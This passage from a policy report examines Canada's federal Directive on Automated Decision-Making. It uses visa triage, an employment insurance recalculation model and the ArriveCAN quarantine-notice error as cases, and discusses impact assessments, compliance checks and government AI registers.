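On a routine file, though, eligibility has already been decided when the officer receives it. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee, describes the officer's next task as a review for admissibility. An officer who finds no security or criminal concern has little reason to reopen eligibility. An applicant wrongly found eligible then gets a visa and is unlikely to complain.

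IRCC published the AIA for the visa models on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the expansion. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a question from a member of Parliament, confirms that the result was Level II. It lists seven assessments, all at Level II, including those for tools that handled spouses' applications and refugee sponsorships.

IRCC's assessment of a related tool, which automates triage of work permit applications inside Canada, gives an idea of the scores behind these ratings. It shows a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. On the 126-point scale then in use, 52 is about 41%, well inside Level II. Two more mitigation points would have triggered the 15% deduction and lowered the result to 35%, still Level II.

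At Level II, the directive would allow the visa system to decide without an officer. IRCC also cites a section of the immigration statute that permits automated systems to make decisions, so it keeps officers in charge of visas by choice. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes another Level II system, which approved eligibility, recorded admissibility and made the final approval on some applications under an emergency travel programme for Ukrainians.

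### Speed, samples and an early peer review

By January 2022 IRCC had used the visa models on more than 1 million applications from high-volume countries. The department's strategy gives a figure of more than 7 million, but that covers similar automation across its temporary and permanent programmes.

IRCC reports that routine files move 87% faster. According to the committee briefing, this refers to the eligibility assessment, not the time an applicant waits for a visa. The phrase is also ambiguous. If it means 87% less time, a ten-minute eligibility check would now take 1.3 minutes. If it means staff work through files at 1.87 times the old speed, the check would take about 5.3 minutes.

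For quality assurance, the department sends some of the applications that the system has selected for automatic approval of eligibility to a full human review instead. The briefing gives the share only as "a certain percentage", so an outsider cannot judge how small an error the sample could detect. The method is sound, particularly if the reviewing officers don't know that the system had selected the file, but the briefing doesn't specify whether they do.

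The sample can reveal people whom the system found eligible but an officer would not, but it can't reveal people who should have been in the routine stream and ended up in the slower one. In wider reviews of its tools, IRCC's standard is that results should be consistent with those for applications that officers review in full. This is a good test of whether software matches officers' decisions, but a tool that reproduced their mistakes would also pass.

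IRCC's *Using technology responsibly* adds that the department monitors its tools for unintended effects on Charter-protected groups. That monitoring could catch uneven results that a comparison with officers would miss. Published figures by country and group would let others check for them too.

According to the Government of Canada record for the assessment, the National Research Council prepared the peer review in 2018, and it does not cover everything in the directive, which took effect the following year. The review therefore could not have examined the 2022 updates to the China and India models or the third model, which added applicants from the rest of the world. IRCC did more for a later tool for International Experience Canada work permits, posting a peer review and a Gender-based Analysis Plus along with the AIA.

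### The objection that sorting shapes outcomes

Meurrens suggests that an officer who knows which tier a file is in might be "implicitly swayed". In the 2017 pilot he describes, the tiers were low, medium and high risk. IRCC now speaks of complexity, but in its strategy it still describes the files that qualify for automatic treatment as straightforward and "low risk". An officer who knows this could easily infer that the other applicants are higher risk.

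Officers might also become stricter without seeing any label, because the sorting changes the mix of files they review. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants deserve a visa, and the system takes out 500 routine files, 495 of them deserving. Only 305 of the remaining 500 applicants, or 61%, deserve approval. An officer who used to refuse one file in five now has good reason to refuse about two in five, and may come to expect problems in every file. None of the sources here measures whether officers become stricter in this way.

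The models are supposed to separate likely approvals from the rest, so a higher refusal rate in the complex stream would not prove the objection. A fair test would give similar files to officers who know each file's stream and to officers who don't. The existing quality-assurance sample could supply some of those files.

The past decisions that such models learn from give some reason for concern. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that a parliamentary committee examined study permit approval rates for French-speaking African applicants and concluded in 2022 that racial bias was a factor. Their approval rate had fallen as low as 27%. By 2023 it was 34%, against 38% for English-speaking African applicants. These figures cover study permits, so they aren't direct evidence about the visa models, but the same article notes that no comparable independent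 review has examined whether AI triage produces uneven outcomes.

IRCC replies that sorting only matches files with officers who have the right skills, and that it does so "without influencing their decisions". The department trains officers that they need not refuse a file because it was not approved automatically. In its work permit assessment, it says it also tells officers that the triage bins do not indicate a client's risk. For visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada, it says officers approve most of the files that the tool does not.

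The department's reply is strongest on refusals. No applicant is refused a visa on the basis of a rule alone, and an officer assesses everyone outside the routine stream. On whether the system influences officers, the department mostly describes its intentions and its training, and Green found that training does not eliminate automation bias.

IRCC takes a firmer precaution with its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. The tool, also at Level II, looks for patterns in confirmed fraud and helps the department identify temporary resident applications that may need more verification. IRCC does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide those applications, so they cannot defer to a flag they do not see. IRCC could also withhold the visa bins from officers, although they may still guess the stream from the kind of files they receive.

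IRCC applies a narrow test to triage in general. It states on its page about its tools that a tool needs an AIA only if it recommends or makes an administrative decision. That was the threshold in the 2021 directive, and the 2023 text widened it. IRCC lists the AIA for study permit triage as "not required", which may be wrong if its officers wrote the triage rules from experience. However, the page lists an AIA as "in progress" for a spreadsheet aid whose description matches Chinook.

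### The employment insurance workload model

When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. Electronic records of employment, in which employers report a worker's hours and earnings, have made this much more common. The workload has been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and it rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada proposed a machine learning model to reduce the backlog.

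The model works on claims that have ended or gone dormant, while officers give priority to active ones. It is a random forest, a method that trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions. For each recalculation, it predicts whether the benefit rate will go up, go down or stay the same. It does not rank claims by urgency, although the department describes its use as prioritizing.

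If the model predicts a change, an officer recalculates the claim and determines the amount. The prediction affects only how soon this happens. An increase means the department has underpaid the claimant, and a decrease means it has overpaid.

If the model predicts no change, the programme can close the item. Staff review a random sample of these files, and an officer does the recalculation if the client asks about the claim. A separate branch reviews undeclared contentious issues. The model's prediction is in effect final for any item that staff do not sample and the client does not ask about.

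The department nevertheless reported partial automation, the option for systems that support an officer. That answer fits the files with a predicted change reasonably well, but it fits poorly for "no change" items, which the programme closes without a recalculation, even if an employee closes them. The directive allows this at Level I, so the mismatch did not break the rule on human decisions, but the answer does affect the score.

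### The 90% accuracy figure and the missing points

The department says the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims whose benefits will not change. This figure could mean two things, with quite different implications for claimants.

Suppose the model examines 100,000 recalculations, 70,000 of which would leave the benefit unchanged. On the first reading, the model identifies 90% of those 70,000. It correctly clears 63,000 and unnecessarily sends 7,000 to officers, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how many of the other 30,000 it wrongly clears. On the second reading, 90% of the files the model clears are cleared correctly, and the other 10% should have changed someone's benefit. If it cleared 70,000 files, the programme would close 7,000 by mistake.

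Random spot checks could show which reading is closer to the truth. But the assessment gives no sample size, and the 90% figure predates deployment, so it doesn't show how the model performed on live work.

The department describes the worst case as a claimant who is due a higher benefit but whose file the model marks as "no change". It still rated the effect on economic interests as little to none. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many of them had lost their jobs.

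These ratings mattered because the system was close to Level II. Its raw score of 30 was 23.8% of the 126 available points, and Level I's upper limit is 25%. Three more points would have raised it to 26.2%. Its mitigation score of 29 was eight points below the threshold for the deduction.

At Level II, the department would have had to notify claimants about the system, obtain a peer review and complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which it had not done for the data. The notice would have been especially useful because a claimant's inquiry triggers a recalculation by an officer, and claimants are unlikely to inquire if they don't know that the programme has closed their recalculation.

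A peer reviewer might also have questioned two answers that conflict as worded. In the risk section, the department said the model would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. In the mitigation section, it earned a point by saying the information stayed in a closed system with no connection to any other. Correcting either answer would have left the model at Level I, but the conflict suggests that nobody compared the two sections.

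The department also answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, even though it said the system could not produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required. A forest of decision trees is usually hard to follow, unlike a single tree, because its prediction combines the results of many different paths.

### How ArriveCAN told exempt travellers to quarantine

In June 2022 people entering Canada had to submit travel and vaccination details through ArriveCAN. Those who were not fully vaccinated had to take tests and quarantine for 14 days. The app used each submission to work out whether the traveller was exempt, and stored the result in a data field.

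The Canada Border Services Agency released version 3.0 of ArriveCAN on 28 June. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023), the error arose when people using Apple devices selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later. The app then failed to calculate the exemption and left the field at its default value, "false". The error affected about 0.5% of submissions in that period, and about 10,200 people received wrong quarantine instructions.

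Border officers reviewed these travellers' submissions and reached the right result. They worked in a separate application that made its own assessment and correctly showed the travellers as exempt. That application did not display ArriveCAN's field and updated it only when an officer changed something. The officers saw nothing to change, so the field was not updated.

After the travellers had entered the country, ArriveCAN used its own incorrect value to send them app notifications and emails, which ordered them to quarantine and report on their health or risk fines of up to $5,000. It also passed the value to the Public Health Agency. Staff there could telephone people who did not respond, but could not tell from the data that a border officer had treated them as exempt.

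| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2022 | The border agency releases version 3.0 | 0 |
| 14 July 2022 | It identifies the defect | 16 |
| 20 July 2022 | It has released an update that removes the defect | 22 |
| 26 July 2022 | The Public Health Agency first emails a correction to the affected travellers | 28 |
| 4 August 2022 | The Public Health Agency emails them again | 37 |
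| 30 May 2023 | The border agency reports that it has corrected its stored data | 336 |

A traveller who arrived on the first day and obeyed the instruction to quarantine for 14 days would have finished on 12 July, two days before the agency identified the defect.

The agency could have responded sooner, because it already knew such notices were possible. Since at least April 2022, its contact page had offered a form for people who received quarantine notifications although they had qualified as fully vaccinated at the border. Since May, telephone agents had been telling callers to ignore the notices, update the app and explain the situation if a health officer called. This helped people who got through to an agent, but the agency was treating their complaints as individual problems, which did little for everyone else.

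### What the Privacy Commissioner found

The Commissioner decided the case under the Privacy Act. Subsection 6(2) requires a federal institution to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information it uses in decisions about people is accurate. Citing a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on a nearly identical provision, the Commissioner applied this duty to information that software generates as well as to information that people submit.

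The border agency argued that it had collected the information for the Public Health Agency's use. The Commissioner replied that an app the border agency controlled had used the field to send the instructions and to notify the health agency for enforcement. Those decisions were unintended and contradicted the officers' decisions, but they directly affected the travellers.

The agency cited more than 1,800 test cases for the new version and over 2,700 further tests to check that existing functions still worked. It had also issued 177 releases over two and a half years, under emergency orders that kept changing. The Commissioner agreed that reasonable steps did not require perfection. But the agency had not shown that returning to a saved form was unusual, and it had not linked the defect to any urgent change in the rules. After more than two years of running the app, it should have tested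 properly for the mistakes that would hurt people most.

ArriveCAN lacked a human check linking the officer's decision to the notice. The Commissioner would expect an identifiable person to take a positive action, such as selecting an option or signing a form, before a system carries out an adverse decision. The institution should record the information that this person relied on, and only the person's action should trigger the consequences. In ArriveCAN, by contrast, if the officer did nothing, the wrong value stayed in place and the notices went out.

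The Commissioner also criticized how long the correction took. The Commissioner accepted the agency's point that an error in 0.5% of submissions would be hard to spot through passive monitoring. The complaints should still have led to action within days. An automatic comparison of records would have been more reliable than passive monitoring or complaints, because every affected traveller had one record marked "exempt" and another that contradicted it.

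The Commissioner concluded that the agency had violated subsection 6(2) and recommended that it correct the stored values within six months. The agency disagreed with the finding and refused. It argued that the border measures were over, that it no longer used the information and would delete it after two years, and that the travellers already knew about the mistake. The Commissioner feared that other officials might still rely on the data, for example to issue fines. On 30 May 2023, the day the Commissioner's special report went to Parliament, the agency reported that it had corrected the values.

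In a separate, later investigation of ArriveCAN contracts, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found no contravention of the Act. That investigation concerned contractors' access to personal information, so it does not affect the finding about the quarantine notices.

### The assessment that covered another function

The Public Health Agency published a Level II AIA for ArriveCAN in October 2021. According to the Government of Canada record, the assessment covered the automated scanning of travellers' proof of vaccination. The record does not mention quarantine notices, the function that failed, so the Level II rating cannot be assumed to cover them.

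In that assessment, the agency rated the effects as reversible and brief because an officer would inspect any proof of vaccination that the software could not recognize. According to the Commissioner, this contributed to the Level II result. The expected officer review thus helped keep the rating down, but nine months later the notices went out without any officer involved.

The assessment was also late. ArriveCAN launched on 29 April 2020, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency (Re)* (2026). In committee testimony published on openparliament.ca, a critic of the app said that the only assessment he knew of came a year and a half later, and that the department had not repeated it after significant updates. The delay he described fits the dates. The claim about updates is one witness's account, but the duty to repeat the assessment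 could have prompted someone to look at the notices.

It is unclear whether the directive governed the notices. The version then in force (Government of Canada, 2021) covered systems that a department developed or procured after 1 April 2020 and used to recommend or make an administrative decision. The app launched four weeks after that date, though work on it may have started earlier. It arguably made a decision when it ordered people to quarantine, but it was also arguably only supposed to communicate a result that followed from the emergency order and the officer's review. The Commissioner did not rule on whether the directive applied and did not need to, because the Privacy Act applied either way.

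Even if the directive covered the notices, its rule on human decisions would have applied only at Levels III and IV. The border programme had itself chosen to include officers. At Level III, the notices would clearly have broken the rule, since the result they gave people was the opposite of the officer's decision.

### Where the human stood

| | Visa triage | Employment insurance model | ArriveCAN notices |
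|---|---|---|---|
| Published level | Level II | Level I | None found for the notices; Level II for vaccination scanning |
| What the software settled | Favourable eligibility findings on routine files | Which recalculations the programme could close as "no change" | Who received a quarantine order after entry |
| What a person settled | Eligibility on other files, admissibility, and every final decision | Recalculations with a predicted change, sampled files and client inquiries | Whether the traveller was exempt, at the border |
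| Error most likely to go unnoticed | An ineligible applicant found eligible | A claimant who is owed more money | None for long, because travellers complained |

A visa officer must act on every file before an automatic finding can lead to a visa, and every refusal starts with an officer. The weakness is that officers may look less closely at files with a favourable finding, and the sorting may influence how they view the other applicants.

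In the employment insurance programme, officers review the claims that the model predicts will change and only a sample of the rest. Careful officers can't make up for this, because most of the mistakes that cost claimants money are in files they never see. The size of the sample therefore matters more than the quality of each officer's review.

The ArriveCAN officers had the file and the authority to decide, and they decided correctly, but they did not control the notice that followed. An audit of their decisions would have found nothing wrong, and more training would not have helped. The agency needed to connect the notice to the officers' decision, or block the notice until it matched.

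The Commissioner's standard for adverse decisions distinguishes the systems more clearly than their impact levels do. Part of that standard requires a person to take positive action. A visa refusal meets this requirement because nothing happens to the applicant until an officer refuses. A wrongly closed recalculation doesn't meet it, because the claimant loses money by default, without a person having decided that the benefit should stay the same. The directive permits this at Level I. The Privacy Act's accuracy duty has no such exemption for systems with low impact scores, so it probably applies to the model's "no change" label as it did to ArriveCAN's "false".

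## Checking whether departments comply

The directive requires departments to publish a good deal of information, so an applicant, journalist or lawyer can partly check compliance without special access. However, the documents are scattered, and departments don't publish most of those that would show whether an officer really made a decision.

### How an outsider can check a system

A check can start with the Open Government Portal, where departments post their AIAs. A record may describe the programme before it mentions any software, so it helps to search for "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" together with the department's name. One record from Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, opens with Service Canada's responsibility for inspecting employers. If the search finds nothing, the department may have broken the directive, but the system may also be outside the directive's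 scope, older than April 2020, or still in development.

The next step is to compare the assessment's date with the system's launch date. Since the 2023 amendments, departments have had to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI, also notes. The directive previously set no deadline, and Bitar and colleagues warned in the third review that departments could delay publication until well after launch. A department that published an assessment in 2021, after the system had launched, may therefore have broken no rule.

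The Open Government Portal gives each record a release date and a modification date, but only the release date is useful here. Seven assessments from four departments have modification dates between 20 and 22 November 2024. So many teams are unlikely to have reassessed their systems in the same three days, so someone probably made a bulk change to the records. The Government of Canada record for Transport Canada's air cargo tool also has a date from those three days, although Kaye had described that assessment in August. Comparing the files is a more reliable way to check whether a department has updated an assessment.

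For a system at Level II or above, the record should include a peer review or a summary of one. A reader should check which version of the system the reviewers saw. The notice to clients should appear where people use the service, such as on the web page, application form or app. An archived copy of the page can show whether the notice was there at launch.

Explanations are harder to check because the department sends them only to the people it refuses, though a lawyer with several refused clients can compare their letters. Bitar and colleagues recommended that an explanation cover the system's role in the decision, the training and client data, how the system processed that data, and the output. A letter that only lists the programme's eligibility rules covers none of these.

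The last public document is the report on results. The 2023 text requires it to cover how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives. A department could arguably satisfy this with figures on speed alone, so readers should also look for error rates. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments publish this information on the Open Government Portal, alongside the assessment.

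The assessment describes the process the department says it has, but none of these documents proves that a human made the final decision at Level III or IV. To check the department's description, an outsider would need officers' notes, access logs and records of overrides, which they might obtain through an access to information request or a court case.

### The check applied to five systems

The table shows the results of the timing and peer review checks for five systems with fairly informative records. Knockri is a staffing tool that the Treasury Board Secretariat itself planned to try.

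| System | Assessment released | Evidence about the launch | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa triage | 21 January 2022 | First pilot in 2018; expansion announced on 24 January 2022 | Dates from 2018 |
| ArriveCAN vaccination scanning | 27 October 2021 | App launched on 29 April 2020; scanning may have started later | Not among the record's keywords |
| International Experience Canada work permits | 7 November 2023 | No launch date in the record | Posted with the assessment |
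| Knockri pilot | 28 February 2024 | Record describes a "proposed pilot" | Not among the record's keywords |
| Passport facial recognition | 20 August 2025 | Record says the programme "uses" the technology | Listed among the record's keywords |

Judging by its release date on the Open Government Portal, the visa assessment was published in time for the expansion. It was too late for the earlier models, but those began before the directive applied to new systems. The portal's record for Knockri uses the word "proposed", which suggests that the Secretariat published its assessment before launch.

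The passport programme's assessment, by contrast, may have been late. According to the Open Government Portal, the programme already "uses" facial recognition to confirm identities and detect fraud. If the department launched the tool before August 2025, the assessment was late, unless the tool was old enough to be exempt until it changed significantly.

Peer review is also uneven. The visa review predates the models now in use. The work permit and passport records are better, although a keyword in a record shows only that a review exists. ArriveCAN's assessment predates the duty to publish reviews, and Knockri would not have needed a peer review at Level I.

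The portal records aren't enough to determine whether any of the five departments gave proper notice or explained its refusals. On results, IRCC publishes a speed figure for visa triage that doesn't include an error rate. The five systems show how much the public record covers, but they are not a random sample, so they don't show how often departments comply.

### Counting the published assessments

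Departments had published five assessments by the third review, in 2022. Kaye counted 22 in August 2024. Portal records show at least three more since then, for the border agency's Remote Reporting programme (November 2024), employer inspections (June 2025) and passport facial recognition. If departments have withdrawn none, they had published at least 25 by August 2025.

The table covers 18 of them. The portal's search results do not show impact levels, so the levels here come from the assessments or from departments' statements elsewhere.

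| Department | Assessments | Level I | Level II | Level not in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada Border Services Agency | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
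| Transport Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Department not named in the copied record | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **1** | **5** | **12** |

None of the six levels shown in the table is III or IV, so the directive would have allowed all six systems to decide without an officer. Only systems at levels III and IV can show whether departments comply with the requirement for a human decision. The number of such systems is unknown, because the other 12 assessments, and the seven or more outside the table, could include some.

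IRCC accounts for eight of the 18. The table shows four of them at Level II: visitor visa triage, refugee sponsorships, work permits inside Canada, and the tool in a Government of Canada record for spouses and common-law partners applying from within Canada. The other four are the Open Government Portal entries for visitor records and for International Experience Canada work permits, and two passport tools. IRCC's 2023 answer to Parliament listed seven Level II assessments, but that list and the table do not cover the same tools. The table gives a level only where it is confirmed for the particular tool, so more than four of the eight may be at Level II.

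The assessment without a named department covers an online service for making access to information and privacy requests. It is probably one of the earliest, since the Government of Canada description still refers to the "proposed" directive and to around 57 questions.

A researcher could fill in the missing levels fairly quickly by collecting the assessment files, extracting the answers and recalculating every score under the edition that the department used. Most of the records include the assessment as a PDF and as a JSON file, a structured format that software can read.

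### Two registers of government AI

Two other lists suggest how many systems might need an assessment. Researchers at the Starling Centre at Western University launched the Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) register in April 2024. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) lists the register's developers as Joanna Redden, Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann. According to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, Redden compiled it from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access to information requests.

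In November 2025, the federal government followed with its own register, which it presented as part of the AI strategy for the public service (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the complete dataset of 409 systems from 42 institutions.

| | Published assessments | TAG register | Federal AI register |
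|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the count | August 2024 | April 2024 | November 2025 |
| Total | 22 | 303 tools | 409 systems |
| Compiled by | Individual departments | University researchers | Federal government |
| Method | Departments post their own questionnaires | News reports, parliamentary documents and access requests | Existing government records, including AIAs |
| Coverage | Systems whose departments completed and published an AIA | Automated tools, 95% of them federal | AI systems in development, in use or no longer in use |

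Subtracting the number of assessments from the 409 systems in the federal register does not give the number of violations, because the two lists cover different systems. The register includes translation software, legal research tools and chatbots that answer general questions, which usually make no administrative decisions. It also includes systems at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not bind. Conversely, the directive covers rule-based systems that use no AI and may therefore be missing from the register.

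Whether a system needs a published assessment can also depend on timing. Das and colleagues found that 44% of the systems in the federal register (about 180) were in development and 39% (about 160) were in production. Those in development may not yet have needed a published assessment, and some of those in production are probably older than April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's description, the register also covers systems that departments used in the past. In addition, one assessment can cover several models, as IRCC's visa assessment does.

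A system's primary user is a poor guide to whether the directive applies. In the federal register, 86.3% of systems are for government employees, but such systems can still affect the public, as when a tool flags travellers for a border officer. The use of personal information does not settle the question either, because 21.4% of systems use it but 24.4% of entries do not specify their data practices.

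The two registers also share some sources. As the OECD entry on the federal register describes, officials assembled its first version from material such as AIAs, access requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The TAG researchers had also used access requests and parliamentary documents, so many systems probably appear in both registers. A system that no department had disclosed could easily be missing from both.

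*Bureaucratic Silences* cites a finding that only 4% of the 303 tools in the TAG register had publicly available government assessments. That would be about 12 tools, fewer than the 22 assessments Kaye counted in the same year. Both figures could be right if some assessed systems were missing from the TAG register. The 4% figure shows how little the public could read about these tools, but it isn't a compliance rate, because many of them may not have needed an assessment.

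Readers could calculate a real compliance rate from the register if each entry stated whether the directive applies, gave the reason, and linked to the assessment. The fields that Das and colleagues list include the developer, the data sources and the development status, but not an impact level. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promised broader information, covering quality assurance, accountability and bias identification. But its indicator required only an early version built from existing data, and the government marked the milestone complete in December 2025.

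Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that the United Kingdom registers "algorithmic tools", France keeps an inventory of public sector algorithms, and each American agency maintains its own inventory of AI uses. "Algorithmic tools" would suit Canada's directive better than "AI" does, because the directive applies regardless of the technology. Western University (2024) noted that the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as drafted, would not have applied to the government's own use of AI.

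### Why the known levels are low

Most government software may be low-risk. The federal register partly supports this explanation, since many of its entries are for summarizing, searching or translating documents. But it also includes systems with more serious uses, such as the border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which produces ranked matches and security flags for travellers. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues call it high-risk, but that label did not come from an AIA.

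Departments may also design systems to avoid the higher levels. IRCC's visa models can find applicants eligible but cannot refuse them. A department might choose that design to protect applicants, to lower the score, or both. The directive has arguably worked if a department gives up automatic refusals because a higher level would bring more duties, but clients gain nothing if it changes only the description of the system to get below the threshold. Readers usually cannot tell from the published assessment which of these happened, because nobody outside the department sees the earlier drafts.

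Lenient scoring is harder to rule out. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest option when they do not know an answer, and a system needs about half of all the risk points to reach Level III. The refugee sponsorship tool is rated Level II, which the Secretariat defines as "moderate impact", even though a wrong refusal could leave a family in danger. The tool's limited role may justify that rating, but a reader would need to see the reasons for each answer to judge.

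One way to test for lenient scoring would be to check whether results bunch just below a threshold. Under the 126-point edition, the employment insurance model had a raw score of 30, which was 1.5 points below Level I's limit, and the tool for work permits inside Canada had a raw score of 52, which was 11 points below Level II's limit. Two scores are far too few to show a pattern. A stronger test would be to have independent teams rescore the same systems without knowing the department's result.

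The missing assessments could also be the ones that matter most. Departments may be slower to publish when a system is controversial or concerns security, and some national security systems are outside the directive. The published assessments would then make federal automation look safer than it is. *Bureaucratic Silences* reports that few of the register's entries had completed assessments and suggests a gap between the requirement and practice. The study did not determine which entries needed an assessment, so it cannot show how large that gap is.

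The scoring rule and the types of tools departments have published probably explain much of the pattern, since a system can have serious effects and fall well short of half the points. Departments may also have left some systems unpublished, particularly border and security systems. If Level III systems are in fact very rare, the rule on human decisions has had little practical effect so far, and most human review in federal systems exists because departments chose it or another law required it.

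### What official reviews have examined

The Secretariat's third review gives a candid account of the directive's early years, but it represents the views of the Secretariat's data and AI policy team, not an official government position. In it, Bitar and colleagues gave several reasons for the low number of assessments: the directive covered only systems from April 2020 onwards, departments had moved resources to the pandemic response, and many institutions may not have known about the directive or understood what it covered.

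The last reason suggests non-compliance, unlike the first, because a department that has not heard of the directive is unlikely to complete an assessment for a system that needs one. The team expected more assessments to be published as awareness grew, and the number rose from five in 2022 to 22 in August 2024. Better compliance could explain the increase, but departments may also have launched more systems.

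Bitar and colleagues acknowledged that the original six-month review schedule also left the policy team less time to help departments apply the directive through outreach and guidance. The first review's amendments took more than 18 months to finalize, and the team could have two reviews under way at once.

By the fourth review, in 2024, the Secretariat's stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that the Chief Information Officer monitor how departments carried out the directive and recommend improvements. The Secretariat would also publish on the portal an annual summary of the signed reports that departments sent before launch.

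An annual summary would help outsiders considerably, because they could compare the systems departments reported with the assessments on the portal and ask about any that were missing. However, the official who signs the summary would also be responsible for the system, and a department that wrongly considered a system out of scope would not report it. The Government of Canada chronology does not list an annual summary among the changes of June 2025.

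The third review examined the directive's wording and the problems officials had met in applying it, and the fourth proposed ways to monitor departments. Neither was a government-wide audit. To audit compliance, an auditor would need a list of covered systems, including those without an assessment. The auditor would then check a sample against each duty, recalculate the scores, and examine officers' decisions at Levels III and IV.

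Many official reports discuss automated systems without testing departments against the directive's list of duties. The Privacy Commissioner's ArriveCAN investigation discussed the app's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), but the finding was about accuracy under the Privacy Act. Parliamentary committees have heard complaints about Chinook and studied racial bias in study permits. An internal audit of a benefits programme might cite an AIA as evidence that managers had considered risk, but this would confirm only that the assessment exists, without showing whether its answers are right.

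The Commissioner examined ArriveCAN's records and tests in detail, so the findings are strong evidence about that app. But they don't show how many other departments made similar mistakes. A count of published assessments covers more departments but doesn't show whether their officers caught errors.

### What researchers have found

Academic studies have mostly examined what departments disclose. *Bureaucratic Silences* sorted the federal register's entries under three headings: algorithmic decision-making, bureaucratic processes and human discretion. One researcher did the initial coding, and all four discussed and revised it. They did not calculate agreement between independent coders, so the percentages taken from the register's fields are more reliable than the study's judgments about how entries portray AI.

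The study found that entries emphasize speed and efficiency but seldom explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognize its failures. For Fuzzy Search, the register gives almost no information on how border officers review the flags. The entry does not make clear whether officers can treat a flag as advice or whether it triggers mandatory screening.

The researchers argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as something people can contest. That is a fair criticism of a register meant to build trust, but a short entry without training details does not show that the department failed to train anyone. Those details belong more naturally in the AIA and peer review, so missing assessments are a bigger problem than brief register entries.

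Departments developed 43.3% of the systems in the register in-house, and outside vendors supplied 38.1%, including 46 systems from Microsoft. A department that buys a system may find it harder to answer the AIA's questions about training data or to give a peer reviewer access to the model. The study did not compare the quality of assessments for purchased and in-house systems.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines disclosure from the applicant's side by comparing IRCC's visa assessment and its peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasized transparency, procedural safeguards and limited effects, while applicants pooled their experiences to guess how the department made decisions.

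The study identifies three gaps between the documents and applicants' experiences. Applicants could not see the logic behind decisions, even though the department had published an assessment. The documents described a uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on their position in the international visa system. Waiting also affected their lives in ways the assessment did not adequately capture.

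A triage tool can speed up one person's file and leave another's waiting, even if an officer eventually approves both. The AIA includes a question about how long a decision's effects may last, but this delay comes before the decision. Departments could address this by publishing waiting times for each stream, broken down by country.

Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and people with delayed or refused applications may be more likely to post. Applicants also usually cannot tell whether a delay came from the triage model, a security check or a shortage of staff. The study is therefore stronger evidence that publication did not make the process understandable than that the model caused any particular delay.

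An earlier paper, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), criticized the assessments themselves. It examined a completed assessment for a Canadian tool that reads and evaluates employee reviews. The paper found that the assessment included little discussion of why the system might cause harm, and that its yes-or-no questions left no room for elaboration. The assessment's questions about training data covered only the general type of data.

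That criticism rests on one assessment and an old edition of the questionnaire. The 2025 edition asks more about the system and its data and gives teams more space to explain their answers. A researcher could test whether departments use that space well by comparing assessments from before and after the change and counting how many of the explanations are specific to the system.

These studies do not measure whether the directive improves officers' decisions. Testing that would require access to files and people, preferably in departments that changed how officers reviewed a system's output. Comparing error rates before and after such a change would be far more informative than counting documents again.

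### Sanctions in practice

Bitar and colleagues reported in the third review that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. That finding covers only about the directive's first three years, and the Secretariat may have used milder measures. The government's compliance framework starts with training, education and collaboration. In more severe cases, it allows financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority.

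The lack of disciplinary action in those years is weak evidence of good compliance, because officials are unlikely to be penalized for a missing assessment that nobody has noticed. The policy team relied largely on departments to recognize that a system was covered, and it had little time to look for departments that had not done so.

Discipline might not have been appropriate in many early cases. If a team had never heard of the directive, training its staff and requiring an assessment would probably have helped clients more than fining a manager. A penalty is easier to justify when a department keeps using a system after the Secretariat has told it to complete an assessment, or knowingly gives false answers.

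Outside pressure has sometimes worked without a sanction. The border agency reported correcting its ArriveCAN data only when the Privacy Commissioner's report went to Parliament. That case arose under the Privacy Act, so it wasn't enforcement of the directive. But it suggests that a finding that names a particular system can get a department to act, and that a general count of assessments is less likely to.

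## Challenging an assisted decision in court

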